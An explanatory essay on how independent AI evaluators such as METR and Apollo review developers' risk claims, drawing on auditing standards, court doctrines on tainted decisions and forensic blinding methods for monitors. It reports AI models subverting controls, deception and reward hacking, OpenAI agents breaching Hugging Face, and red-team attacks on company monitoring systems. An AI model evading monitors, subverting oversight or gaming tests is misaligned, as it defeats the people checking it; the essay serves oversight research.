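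METR is fairly independent financially. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

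*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Relying on donations doesn't solve that problem, since an evaluator that takes no fee still needs the company's permission to come back.

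### METR's October review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The three METR researchers call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, so all their evidence came from the account they were reviewing.

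Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes to wording and methodology after feedback from the company, but changed none of its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

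That last doubt makes the agreement weaker evidence of low risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that a review like this one would conclude "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. By Bayes' rule, agreement multiplies the odds of high risk by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. Someone who began with a 10% probability of high risk should lower it only to about 6.6%.

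METR expects low risk mainly because the model's capabilities are limited. Anthropic's argument includes that claim but adds others about training and about measures that would limit the harm. If the next model is much more capable, METR's main reason will weaken even if the safeguards stay the same. METR's agreement therefore doesn't confirm that the safeguards work.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But Anthropic had chosen the examples, so METR could not tell from them how common such failures were. Readers of the public version can't check METR's reasoning because they can't see the examples.

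METR has also started from a developer's argument and rejected it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about the risks of models automating AI research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. METR then published an updated review that covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

METR had much more information when it reviewed the August report's section on the same subject. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report, extensive internal data, and interviews with staff during about 11 weeks of work. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

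This time Anthropic did use its right to redact. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that the redactions removed some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. METR could disclose that there were redactions. The October review was published in full, although it could have been vetoed. The November work rested on far better evidence, but the public can't see some of it.

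### The access agreements of October and November 2026

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have, including company computers, office space and internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Otherwise, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees can share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

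Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will be able to publish without approval but will not get employee-like access.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. Each begins with an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays before publication. The table compares the main terms.

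| Evaluator | Who chooses the questions | Who selects the evidence | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR can report on risks, incidents and company practices | METR, outside the three closed categories | Anthropic can redact set categories but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI and Apollo agreed on four questions | OpenAI provides selected models, data and staff contacts; Apollo also runs its own tests | OpenAI can request redactions and controls most use of what staff say |
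| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI and METR agreed on one training run; METR sets priorities within it | METR samples from that run | OpenAI can redact and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The two agreed on a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and staff | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The two agreed on monitoring and debugging of training runs | Goodfire has "deep access", with few details public | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish findings |

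It is less clear how long Anthropic could delay a METR report. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow timely publication and private interviews with staff.

Apollo's assessment is about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the topics as open questions, such as whether training encourages subversion. OpenAI's version, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, presents the same topics as claims to assess, such as "Training did not incentivize subversion." OpenAI's wording therefore already contains the answer the company hopes for.

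Apollo's evidence will include behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. METR will instead look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and can draw its own samples of what the model did during training. This gives METR more informational independence, but only within a single run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed.

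Rules on talking to staff limit what evaluators can find by accident. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards yet exist for such evaluations.

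Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, so readers would know that evidence was missing but not what it was.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer follow-up in early 2027, with broader access. Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI's researchers than an outside check. thezvi also relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down.

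Good access is of limited use to evaluators who lack time to read the material. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, three outside researchers investigated. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a Mother Jones article whose publisher has sued OpenAI, reports that they had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers had to rely on other systems' verdicts, much as a reviewer relies on a monitor's summaries.

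An evaluator can also write its own assessment from the start. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR did not have to follow any one company's argument. But it relied on the companies for private information, and they decided how much of it METR could disclose.

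METR gets more direct evidence when it tries to defeat a company's monitors itself. In a project published in March 2026, one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Another also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's, working with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Both projects found new vulnerabilities. The companies still had to give the researchers access, but a successful attack is evidence of a weakness regardless of what the company concludes in its report.

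### What auditors must test again

Financial auditors also start from a document their client prepared, and the client's internal auditors have often checked parts of it. International Standard on Auditing 610 allows external auditors to use that work only after considering how objective, competent and systematic the internal auditors are. External auditors must do more of the work themselves when it requires more judgement or when the risk of a serious misstatement is higher. They must also repeat some of the internal auditors' work, and they remain solely responsible for the final opinion.

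AS 2605, a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, gives external auditors two ways to test internal auditors' work. They can re-examine some of the same items, or examine similar items that the internal auditors did not. An evaluator of AI monitoring could likewise reread flagged sessions to test the company's judgements about them, but would have to sample unflagged sessions to find what the monitors missed. The October review was based only on Anthropic's report, so it could not do either systematically. It was closer to what accountants call a review, which is less extensive than an audit, relies mainly on questions and analysis, and gives only limited assurance.

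Auditors also have rules about who selects the evidence. Under International Standard on Auditing 505, an auditor who asks outsiders to confirm a client's figures, such as a bank balance, must decide whom to ask and control the requests. If the client blocks a request, the auditor must ask why and look for other evidence. If the client's restrictions leave too little evidence, the auditor must qualify the opinion or, in serious cases, withdraw or decline to give one. By that standard, a list of pre-approved staff would limit what the evaluator could conclude, and the evaluator would have to state the list's effect.

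The comparison has limits because accountants have agreed rules for what a company's accounts must contain. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Evaluators must therefore use a lot of judgement, which under the auditing rules is a reason to do more of the work themselves.

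### Reading the developer's conclusion first

Apparently, no evaluator has reported writing down its own estimate of the risk before reading the developer's. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first shared drafts of its report, which argued that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low but not negligible. METR then asked for more evidence, and both organisations revised their texts.

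METR does bring some earlier evidence of its own. When it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used its own estimate of the model's time horizon, a measure of how long a task the model can complete, which it had not made for the review. According to thezvi, METR's staff began the November work on AI research not expecting AI to speed up that research substantially, yet they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But neither the time-horizon estimate nor the staff's general forecast is a blind verdict on the developer's argument.

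No one appears to have measured whether reading the developer's conclusion changes the evaluator's. A test would need to give at least two teams the same evidence and withhold the company's conclusions from one of them. The experiments on radiologists and fingerprint examiners can't answer the question, because they measured individual judgements about single images or prints, while evaluators work in teams and may spend weeks on one argument. METR's mixed record of agreement and criticism doesn't answer it either, since METR might have reached the same verdicts without reading Anthropic's first.

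## When the law treats a later decision as tainted

Courts often have to decide whether an earlier signal changed a later decision, even though they can't rerun the decision without that signal. In law, taint is the effect of an unlawful or biased earlier act on a later decision or piece of evidence. US judges have developed tests for taint in cases about police searches and employment, and European law has begun to address scores that a machine passes to a person.

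### An unlawful look and a lawful warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant from a magistrate, who must find probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime in the place to be searched. Under the exclusionary rule, prosecutors generally can't use what police found in an unlawful search, or anything the search led them to. The rule is mainly meant to remove the incentive to search unlawfully.

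The independent source doctrine makes an exception for evidence that police also obtained lawfully and independently of the unlawful search. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Murray v. United States*.

In April 1983, federal agents watched Michael Murray and James Carter drive a truck and a camper into a warehouse in South Boston and leave about 20 minutes later. The two men handed the vehicles to other drivers. Agents followed and arrested those drivers and found marijuana in both vehicles. Several agents then forced their way into the warehouse without a warrant. They found nobody inside but saw numerous bales wrapped in burlap. They left the bales in place, kept watch on the building and applied for a warrant without mentioning the entry or what they had seen. A magistrate issued the warrant about eight hours after the entry. The agents went back in and seized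 270 bales of marijuana and notebooks listing customers.

The agents had discovered the same bales twice, once unlawfully and once with a warrant. By four votes to three, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the later discovery could count as independent. It reasoned that the exclusionary rule should put police in the position they would have been in without the violation, and not in a worse one. The evidence is inadmissible under this doctrine if the answer to either of these questions is yes:

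- Did what the agents saw during the unlawful entry prompt them to seek the warrant?
- Did information from that entry reach the magistrate and affect the decision to issue it?

A magistrate who hears nothing about the entry makes a blind decision. But the agents may have asked for that decision only because they already knew what was in the building, so the court must also examine their reasons for asking. Similarly, hiding a flag from a reviewer in a monitoring pipeline does not explain why the item was sent to the reviewer.

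The agents had not mentioned the entry in their warrant application, but the trial judge had never explicitly found that they would have sought a warrant if they had not entered. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore sent the case back for a decision on that point.

### Proving what the officers would have done

The government has to convince the trial court that the unlawful search affected neither the officers' decision to apply for a warrant nor the magistrate's decision to approve it. The majority in *Murray* thought this burden would deter officers from searching before they had a warrant, because an officer with probable cause would be foolish to enter unlawfully and risk losing the use of all the evidence in the building.

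Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the three dissenters, thought officers had little to lose by entering unlawfully before seeking a warrant. Probable cause falls well short of certainty, so a quick look can save them from applying for a warrant to search an empty building. If they find something, they can leave the entry out of the application and testify that they had always intended to get a warrant. A defendant can rarely disprove this. In this case, the same team carried out both searches, and before the entry it had neither started an application nor discussed one. Marshall wanted the government to prove independence with historical facts that others could verify. The majority replied that trial judges don't have to believe officers whose assurances are implausible.

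The two sides also disagreed about which hypothetical to consider. The majority asked whether the agents would have sought a warrant if they had never entered the warehouse, while Marshall asked whether they would have sought one if they had entered and found nothing. In the terms of the experiments described earlier, the majority compared the actual signal with no signal, and Marshall compared it with the opposite signal. The answers can differ because agents who fully intended to apply for a warrant might still have dropped the idea after seeing an empty warehouse. The majority considered that irrelevant because it concerned a search that had not happened.

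The Alameda County District Attorney's Office's *Inevitable Discovery Independent Source*, a guide to California law, lists evidence that can show what officers would have done without the unlawful search. The evidence is strong if, before the search, an officer was already writing the warrant application or was on the way to the station to write it. A court may also consider plausible testimony from the officer, how obvious the probable cause was, and how serious the crime was. A half-written application is better evidence than the rest because it dates from before the search could have influenced the officer.

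The guide also recommends telling the judge about the earlier search, for full disclosure. Officers can do this without revealing what they found, but the judge might still guess that they found something, because officers seldom ask to search a place again after finding nothing.

A related exception, inevitable discovery, covers evidence that police found unlawfully but would eventually have found lawfully. Courts can apply it to each fact separately. In a hit-and-run case described by the Alameda County District Attorney's Office, witnesses had seen the car's licence number, so police would certainly have found the car and the damage to it. But they might not have found it soon enough to see the raindrops that showed someone had just driven it. The court therefore admitted testimony about the damage but not about the raindrops.

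### Second searches of a phone

Mobile phones have produced many recent cases, because police often keep a phone after an unlawful search and can search it again. The Georgia Supreme Court decided one such case, *Tatum v. The State*, in June 2024. A caller had reported someone taking pictures of an 18-year-old woman through her bedroom window, and within minutes a deputy met Mark Tatum walking nearby. Tatum denied having a phone, then produced one whose camera matched the caller's description. When Tatum seemed to be deleting something, the deputy took the phone, and later opened a video on it without a warrant. Officers then described the video in their application for a warrant to search the phone.

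Georgia's Court of Appeals disregarded the video in the warrant application, found that the rest still amounted to probable cause, and allowed the evidence. The Georgia Supreme Court held that this was only half of the test. A warrant can still fail when the remaining material establishes probable cause, because the officers might never have applied for it if they hadn't already looked. The trial court had made no finding on that point, so the Supreme Court sent the case back.

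Some evidence in the record supports the prosecution. Before seeing anything on the phone, the deputy had told Tatum that a search warrant was an option. The deputy may have actually planned to seek one, or may have said this just to get Tatum to cooperate.

In *Tatum v. State*, the ACLU proposed that a warrant should count as untainted only if the unlawful search had no effect in producing it. The Georgia Supreme Court applied a less strict standard, asking only whether the police would have sought the warrant anyway. Under the court's standard, an unlawful search that made officers more confident, or made them apply sooner, does not taint a warrant they would have sought without it.

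The wording of a warrant application can also show what prompted it. In *People v Marinez* (2014), decided by the New York Appellate Division, First Department, an officer looked through an arrested man's phone without a warrant and found two photos of a pistol. The same officer then applied for a warrant, specifically asking to search for photographs. The court concluded that the photos had prompted the application and excluded them, adding that independent probable cause would have made no difference.

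In August 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces reached the opposite result in *United States v. Armour*. Air Force investigators had seized an airman's devices in 2022 after telling the approving authority that someone had uploaded child sexual abuse material through a particular home internet connection. The original report had linked that connection only to a login. Analysts later found such material on the devices, but a military judge excluded it because the investigators had shown reckless disregard for the truth. The judge then gave prosecutors time to seek a new authorisation.

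The 2025 application corrected the error and left out what the analysts had found. The judge accepted that the investigators' reasons for applying dated from before the unlawful search, and that nothing found in that search had reached the colonel who approved the new one. The judge still excluded the evidence again, reasoning that if the government had not kept the devices for three years, there would no longer have been good reason to expect evidence on them. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces rejected this argument, holding that the analysis should have ended once the judge had answered both *Murray* questions in the government's favour.

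The investigators already had the results of the first analysis when they applied. This did not make the new search dependent on the old one, because they had the same grounds for searching before they saw any results. The colonel also knew of a problem with the first authorisation. When the colonel asked about the three-year gap, the colonel was told that the problem concerned the words "upload" and "login", and that there was no reason not to sign. The court did not decide whether an even earlier search, of the airman's home, was unlawful and had tainted the new application.

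In March 2026, the Delaware Superior Court decided *State of Delaware v. Bryan Azofeifa-Ramirez*, a case about a phone that police had first searched under a "general" warrant. Such a warrant is more seriously defective than an overbroad one because it lets officers rummage through almost everything. After the defendant challenged the first warrant, prosecutors obtained a narrower one. Following an earlier decision of the same court, the judge held that the independent source doctrine can apply even after a general warrant, but excluded part of the evidence because the second warrant was also too broad.

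A search can also become tainted after a magistrate has approved a valid warrant. In *People v. d'Estree* (Colorado Court of Appeals, 2024), police investigating a killing searched a suspect's phone under a warrant that set no limits on dates or subject matter. Software tried one PIN after another for about three months until it found the right one. A judge excluded the results, and police obtained a second warrant limited to six weeks of data. They started guessing the PIN again but gave up after seven days and used a six-digit code stuck to the back of the phone, apparently left over from the first search.

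The Colorado Court of Appeals held that the second warrant would have been an independent source, but that using the old PIN to carry it out was unlawful. The court would not assume that police would have found the PIN anyway, because they had abandoned the lawful attempt, which could have taken from a week to eleven years. It reversed the convictions and ordered a new trial. Similarly, a monitor whose prompt contains no flag could still encounter an earlier verdict in a file it opens during the check.

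Prosecutors in an older case, *State v. Lejeune* (2004), separated the two searches more thoroughly, which makes it the closest of these cases to a blind second review. The Georgia Supreme Court recounts that after a judge found the first warrant invalid, the state gave a redacted copy of the file to a new investigator who had no particular knowledge of the earlier evidence. That investigator obtained similar evidence under a second warrant, and the court accepted it as independent.

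### When a company searches first

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a company can scan its own service without a warrant. The *Armour* investigation, for example, began with a report about an account on the messaging app Kik. The amendment does apply if the company acts as the government's agent. To decide this, federal appeals courts commonly ask whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the police or had purposes of its own.

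Federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, but does not require them to look for it. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a federal appeals court held that Yahoo and Facebook had investigated a user for their own business reasons, so the Fourth Amendment did not apply to their searches. A company that wants to keep such material off its service does not become an agent of the police just because it also wants offenders arrested.

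### A biased report and an unbiased manager

Employment law deals with chains of decisions in which the final decision-maker has done nothing wrong. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist whose duties took up one weekend a month and two to three weeks a year. The two sides disputed the facts, but a jury had sided with Staub, so the court viewed the evidence in the light most favourable to him. In that version, Staub's supervisor, Janice Mulally, and her supervisor, Michael Korenchuk, resented his absences, and Mulally asked one of his colleagues to help her "get rid of him".

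In January 2004, Mulally gave Staub a written warning for leaving his work area, under a rule that Staub said did not exist, and ordered him to report to her or Korenchuk whenever he had no patients. In April, Korenchuk told Linda Buck, the head of human resources, that Staub had disobeyed this order. Buck reviewed Staub's personnel file and fired him. Staub then complained that Mulally had made up the grounds for the warning. Buck discussed the complaint with another personnel officer but not with Mulally, and stood by her decision.

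Nobody accused Buck of hostility to the military. Lawyers call this a "cat's paw" case, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts from a fire, then runs off with them and leaves the cat with burnt paws. The jury awarded Staub $57,640, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had not relied blindly on the supervisors. She had also read Staub's file and spoken to one of his co-workers.

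The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of bias, intending the employee to lose their job or suffer similar harm, and that act is a proximate cause of the outcome, meaning the link is direct enough for the law to count. A later decision-maker's own judgement does not automatically break the link. Otherwise, an employer could protect itself from claims by having an isolated official read the employee's file before each dismissal. In this case, the file Buck read contained the disputed warning.

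The employer can still be protected if it proves that a later investigation led to the dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased act. But the biased report may remain a cause if the investigator considers it without finding that the dismissal was "entirely justified" apart from it.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed that Staub's case should continue but thought the rule unfair to careful employers. Alito would have protected an employer whose decision-maker hears that a report may be biased, investigates reasonably and finds too little evidence to dispute it. He argued that a judge who believes a witness has not handed the decision to that witness. The majority answered that a witness plays no part in the events on trial, whereas the supervisors and Buck all acted for the hospital that Staub was suing. It reasoned that an investigator who relies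 on a biased supervisor's facts in effect leaves part of the fact-finding to that supervisor.

A monitor that reads an earlier monitor's summary is in Buck's position. It may reason carefully about the summary, but it relies on the earlier monitor for the facts. So do the researchers in Anthropic's after-the-fact pipeline when they rely on a model's account of a session without opening the session itself.

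Courts are more likely to treat a later decision as independent when the decision-maker gathers the facts again. *Woods v. City of Berwyn* (2015) concerned a fire department lieutenant who was fired over alleged threats against colleagues and blamed the bias of the chief who had brought the charges. But a city board had held a hearing, listened to the witnesses itself and decided whom to believe. A federal appeals court held that this broke the causal link between the chief's alleged bias and the firing, because the board did not rely on the chief's account.

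The cat's paw rule is hard to apply to hiring software because it requires someone who is biased and intends to cause harm. A model trained on a company's past decisions may score older applicants lower without anyone intending it. Applicants can instead claim disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the employer intended. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against him. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let claims against Workday proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent, because its software allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others. In May 2025, the judge provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

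Having a recruiter review the software's shortlist would not necessarily protect those applicants. If the software has rejected them, the recruiter may never see their applications, just as the doctors in the eye-disease study never saw the images the AI had cleared.

### Scores that count as decisions

European data protection law differs in that it can treat the machine's output as the decision itself. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent.

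In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a score for how likely someone is to repay their debts is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant had asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The referring German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

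The court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use the rules on automated decisions to demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender probably couldn't give one. The ruling still allows credit scores, but a score that lenders rely on heavily has to fall under one of the exceptions and come with safeguards.

The court did not say what counts as "strongly." Even if a lender's refusals usually match the scores, that doesn't prove it relied strongly on them, because a lender that looked at the same unpaid debts without the score might refuse most of the same people.

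The court built on the ruling in February 2025, when it held in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result about them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify that the exception for decisions necessary for a contract applies even if a person could have made the decision.

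Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses the person who receives the score. It requires the providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, these people must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names, and to disregard or reverse the system's output. Awareness is a modest requirement, since people who know about a bias may still be subject to it. The article does not require anyone to form a view before seeing the output.

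Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Both people can see the proposed match before they start, so their checks are not blind. The Act originally required these duties to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

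### What would have happened without the signal

All of these tests concern how far a later decision depends on an earlier signal, but courts put the question in different ways.

| Earlier signal | What a court asks | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| What police saw in an unlawful search | Would they have sought the warrant anyway, and did it rest on untainted information? | The prosecution |
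| A biased supervisor's report | Was the dismissal entirely justified apart from the report? | The employer, after the employee shows that the bias was a cause |
| Government encouragement of a company's search | Did the company search for purposes of its own? | Usually the defendant |
| A credit score | Does the lender draw strongly on the score? | The SCHUFA ruling does not settle this |

The tests for warrants and dismissals come closest to determining what would have happened without the signal. The test for dismissals can require more than a prediction that the employer would have made the same decision anyway. Buck might well have fired Staub over some other complaint, but the hospital would have to show that the other complaint was reason enough to fire him.

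A court can't rerun Buck's dismissal decision without the earlier influence, so a great deal depends on who must prove whether that influence changed the outcome. Researchers can show a monitor the same item with and without a flag, but this gives them a rate and doesn't show whether the flag changed a particular verdict. In the worked example, the reviewer who gave way to the flag half the time upheld about 353 flags and would have upheld about 122 of them when blind. If the organisation had to show that a particular verdict would probably have been the same without the flag, it would fail for a typical upheld flag, because the chance is only about 34%. A blind verdict recorded before the reviewer saw the flag would be much better evidence, for the same reason that a half-written warrant application is.

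The analogy with monitors is only partial, because US law does not treat a decision as tainted just because someone was forewarned. Informants had told the agents about Murray's group before anyone entered the warehouse, and the agents were free to act on that information. Buck had received a complaint about Staub from a co-worker, Angie Day, before Korenchuk's report, and Staub's case did not depend on any bias in that complaint. An honest filter's flag is more like Day's complaint than Mulally's warning. The question of what prompted a warrant would also make little sense in most pipelines, because the filter's purpose is to prompt a second look.

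The aims differ as well. The exclusionary rule exists to deter unlawful searches, so courts sometimes throw out accurate evidence. The bales in the warehouse did contain marijuana. An organisation that monitors AI agents mostly wants to know whether an action was harmful, so it has little reason to ignore a true finding because of where it came from.

In other respects, the legal tests are too lenient for monitoring. The court in *Armour* accepted a second search by investigators who already had the results of the first, because they had good reasons for it all along. That may be fair to the police, but the investigators were not blind in the experimental sense, and the fingerprint studies suggest that people can't simply set aside what they know. A reviewer who had a good reason to check an action but had also seen the filter's verdict could pass a test modelled on *Murray* and still defer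 to the filter.

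## Keeping early signals out of the verdict

Unlike a court, an organisation that checks AI agents can decide in advance what each monitor and reviewer will see, and when.

### Withholding the signal

The simplest procedure is to remove scores, labels, authors' names and earlier verdicts from an item before the next judge sees it. Someone has to keep that information, because whoever makes the final decision may need it. In a forensic laboratory, a case manager can do this job, reading the whole file and giving the examiner only what the comparison requires. In an AI pipeline, the software that runs the queue can do it, provided it stores the earlier verdicts where the second monitor can't open them.

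Forensic examiners receive much information they don't need. According to Dror, more than 40% of formal requests for a fingerprint examination include the suspect's criminal record. Dror also recommends separating roles, so that the person who collects prints at a crime scene doesn't compare them later. An AI company could similarly keep the engineers who tuned a filter from labelling its flags. In April 2024, an Oregon court barred prosecutors from presenting a second firearms examiner's confirmation of the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner had known them beforehand.

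Researchers already withhold information from AI judges. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave research agents pairs of prompts that differed in one fact about the user. AI judges then decided which version of the user each report suited, without knowing which prompt or model had produced it. Each judge read every report twice, with the two descriptions of the user in opposite orders, and the researchers kept a result only if both readings agreed. This check doubled the number of readings and left 37% of the 110 pairs of final reports without a usable comparison. The judges may also sometimes have inferred the hidden fact from the report itself. Such leaks are the main weakness of withholding information, since a monitor may also find an earlier verdict in a file or guess it from the referral.

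### Fingerprints and the Mayfield case

Some biasing information is essential to the task. A fingerprint examiner can't compare two prints without seeing the suspect's print, so the only choice is when to see it.

The FBI learned how much this matters from misidentifying Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people, and Spanish police recovered a fingerprint from a bag of detonators. The FBI ran the print through its database, and an examiner decided that one of the candidates, Mayfield, had left it. The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). On May 19 the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free the next day.

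The examiner marked seven features of the Madrid print for the database search before seeing Mayfield's print. After seeing it, the examiner changed the type or position of five of them to fit Mayfield's print better. Comparison with Daoud's finger later showed that four of those five had been marked correctly the first time. The Office of the Inspector General also found that the examiner had raised the number of similarities from 10 to 15 by counting as matches five features that did not exist on Daoud's finger. The examiner told investigators that it was normal practice to disregard the original markings at this stage.

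Mayfield's print itself may have influenced how the examiner read the one from Madrid. This explanation is better supported than the one in CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), which suggests that the examiners may have been biased because Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a terrorist. According to the Inspector General, the FBI learned these facts in the investigation that followed the identification.

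Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert also declared a match. The FBI's verifiers knew that a colleague had already identified Mayfield. However, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) says there was too little evidence to blame the verification procedure. Mayfield's and Daoud's prints were unusually similar, so a blind verifier might have made the same mistake.

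FBI examiners must now finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at any suspect's print. If they notice something new during the comparison, they mark it on a second photograph so the original record stays intact.

### Linear sequential unmasking

Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, describe a stricter version of this approach, called linear sequential unmasking:

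1. The examiner studies the crime-scene evidence alone and records its features.
2. The examiner notes how confident they are in each judgement.
3. The examiner sees the suspect's sample.
4. The examiner may then revise the first analysis, but only within set limits, and documents every change.

An earlier version of the method, from 2008, let examiners make unlimited changes as long as they documented them. Dror and colleagues objected that documentation makes a biased change visible without preventing it. They suggest capping the number of changes, or letting examiners add features but not delete any. Another option is to allow changes to tentative judgements, but either forbid changes to confident ones or send those changes to another examiner for blind review. A cap could have stopped the Mayfield examiner, who changed five of seven features.

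The method suits a monitor that checks another model's reasoning against an official answer. The monitor would mark the earliest false step and record its confidence before seeing the answer. Before it withdrew a confident objection, a second monitor would read the solution without the answer.

Many cases involve more than two pieces of evidence, so Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the method to the order of everything an expert sees. The expert still starts with the evidence itself. Three criteria then determine the order of the rest:

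- Biasing power: how strongly the information pushes the expert towards a particular conclusion.
- Objectivity: how far different experts would agree on what it means.
- Relevance: how essential it is to the task.

The least biasing, most objective and most relevant information comes first. On CSAFE's worksheet, laboratories rate each item from 1 to 5 on each of these criteria and note how they will limit any harm. *Operation makalu air crash* applies the criteria to identifying victims from their teeth. An examiner would look at a photograph before a dental chart, which is less objective, and at records of fillings before a history of gum disease, which is less relevant.

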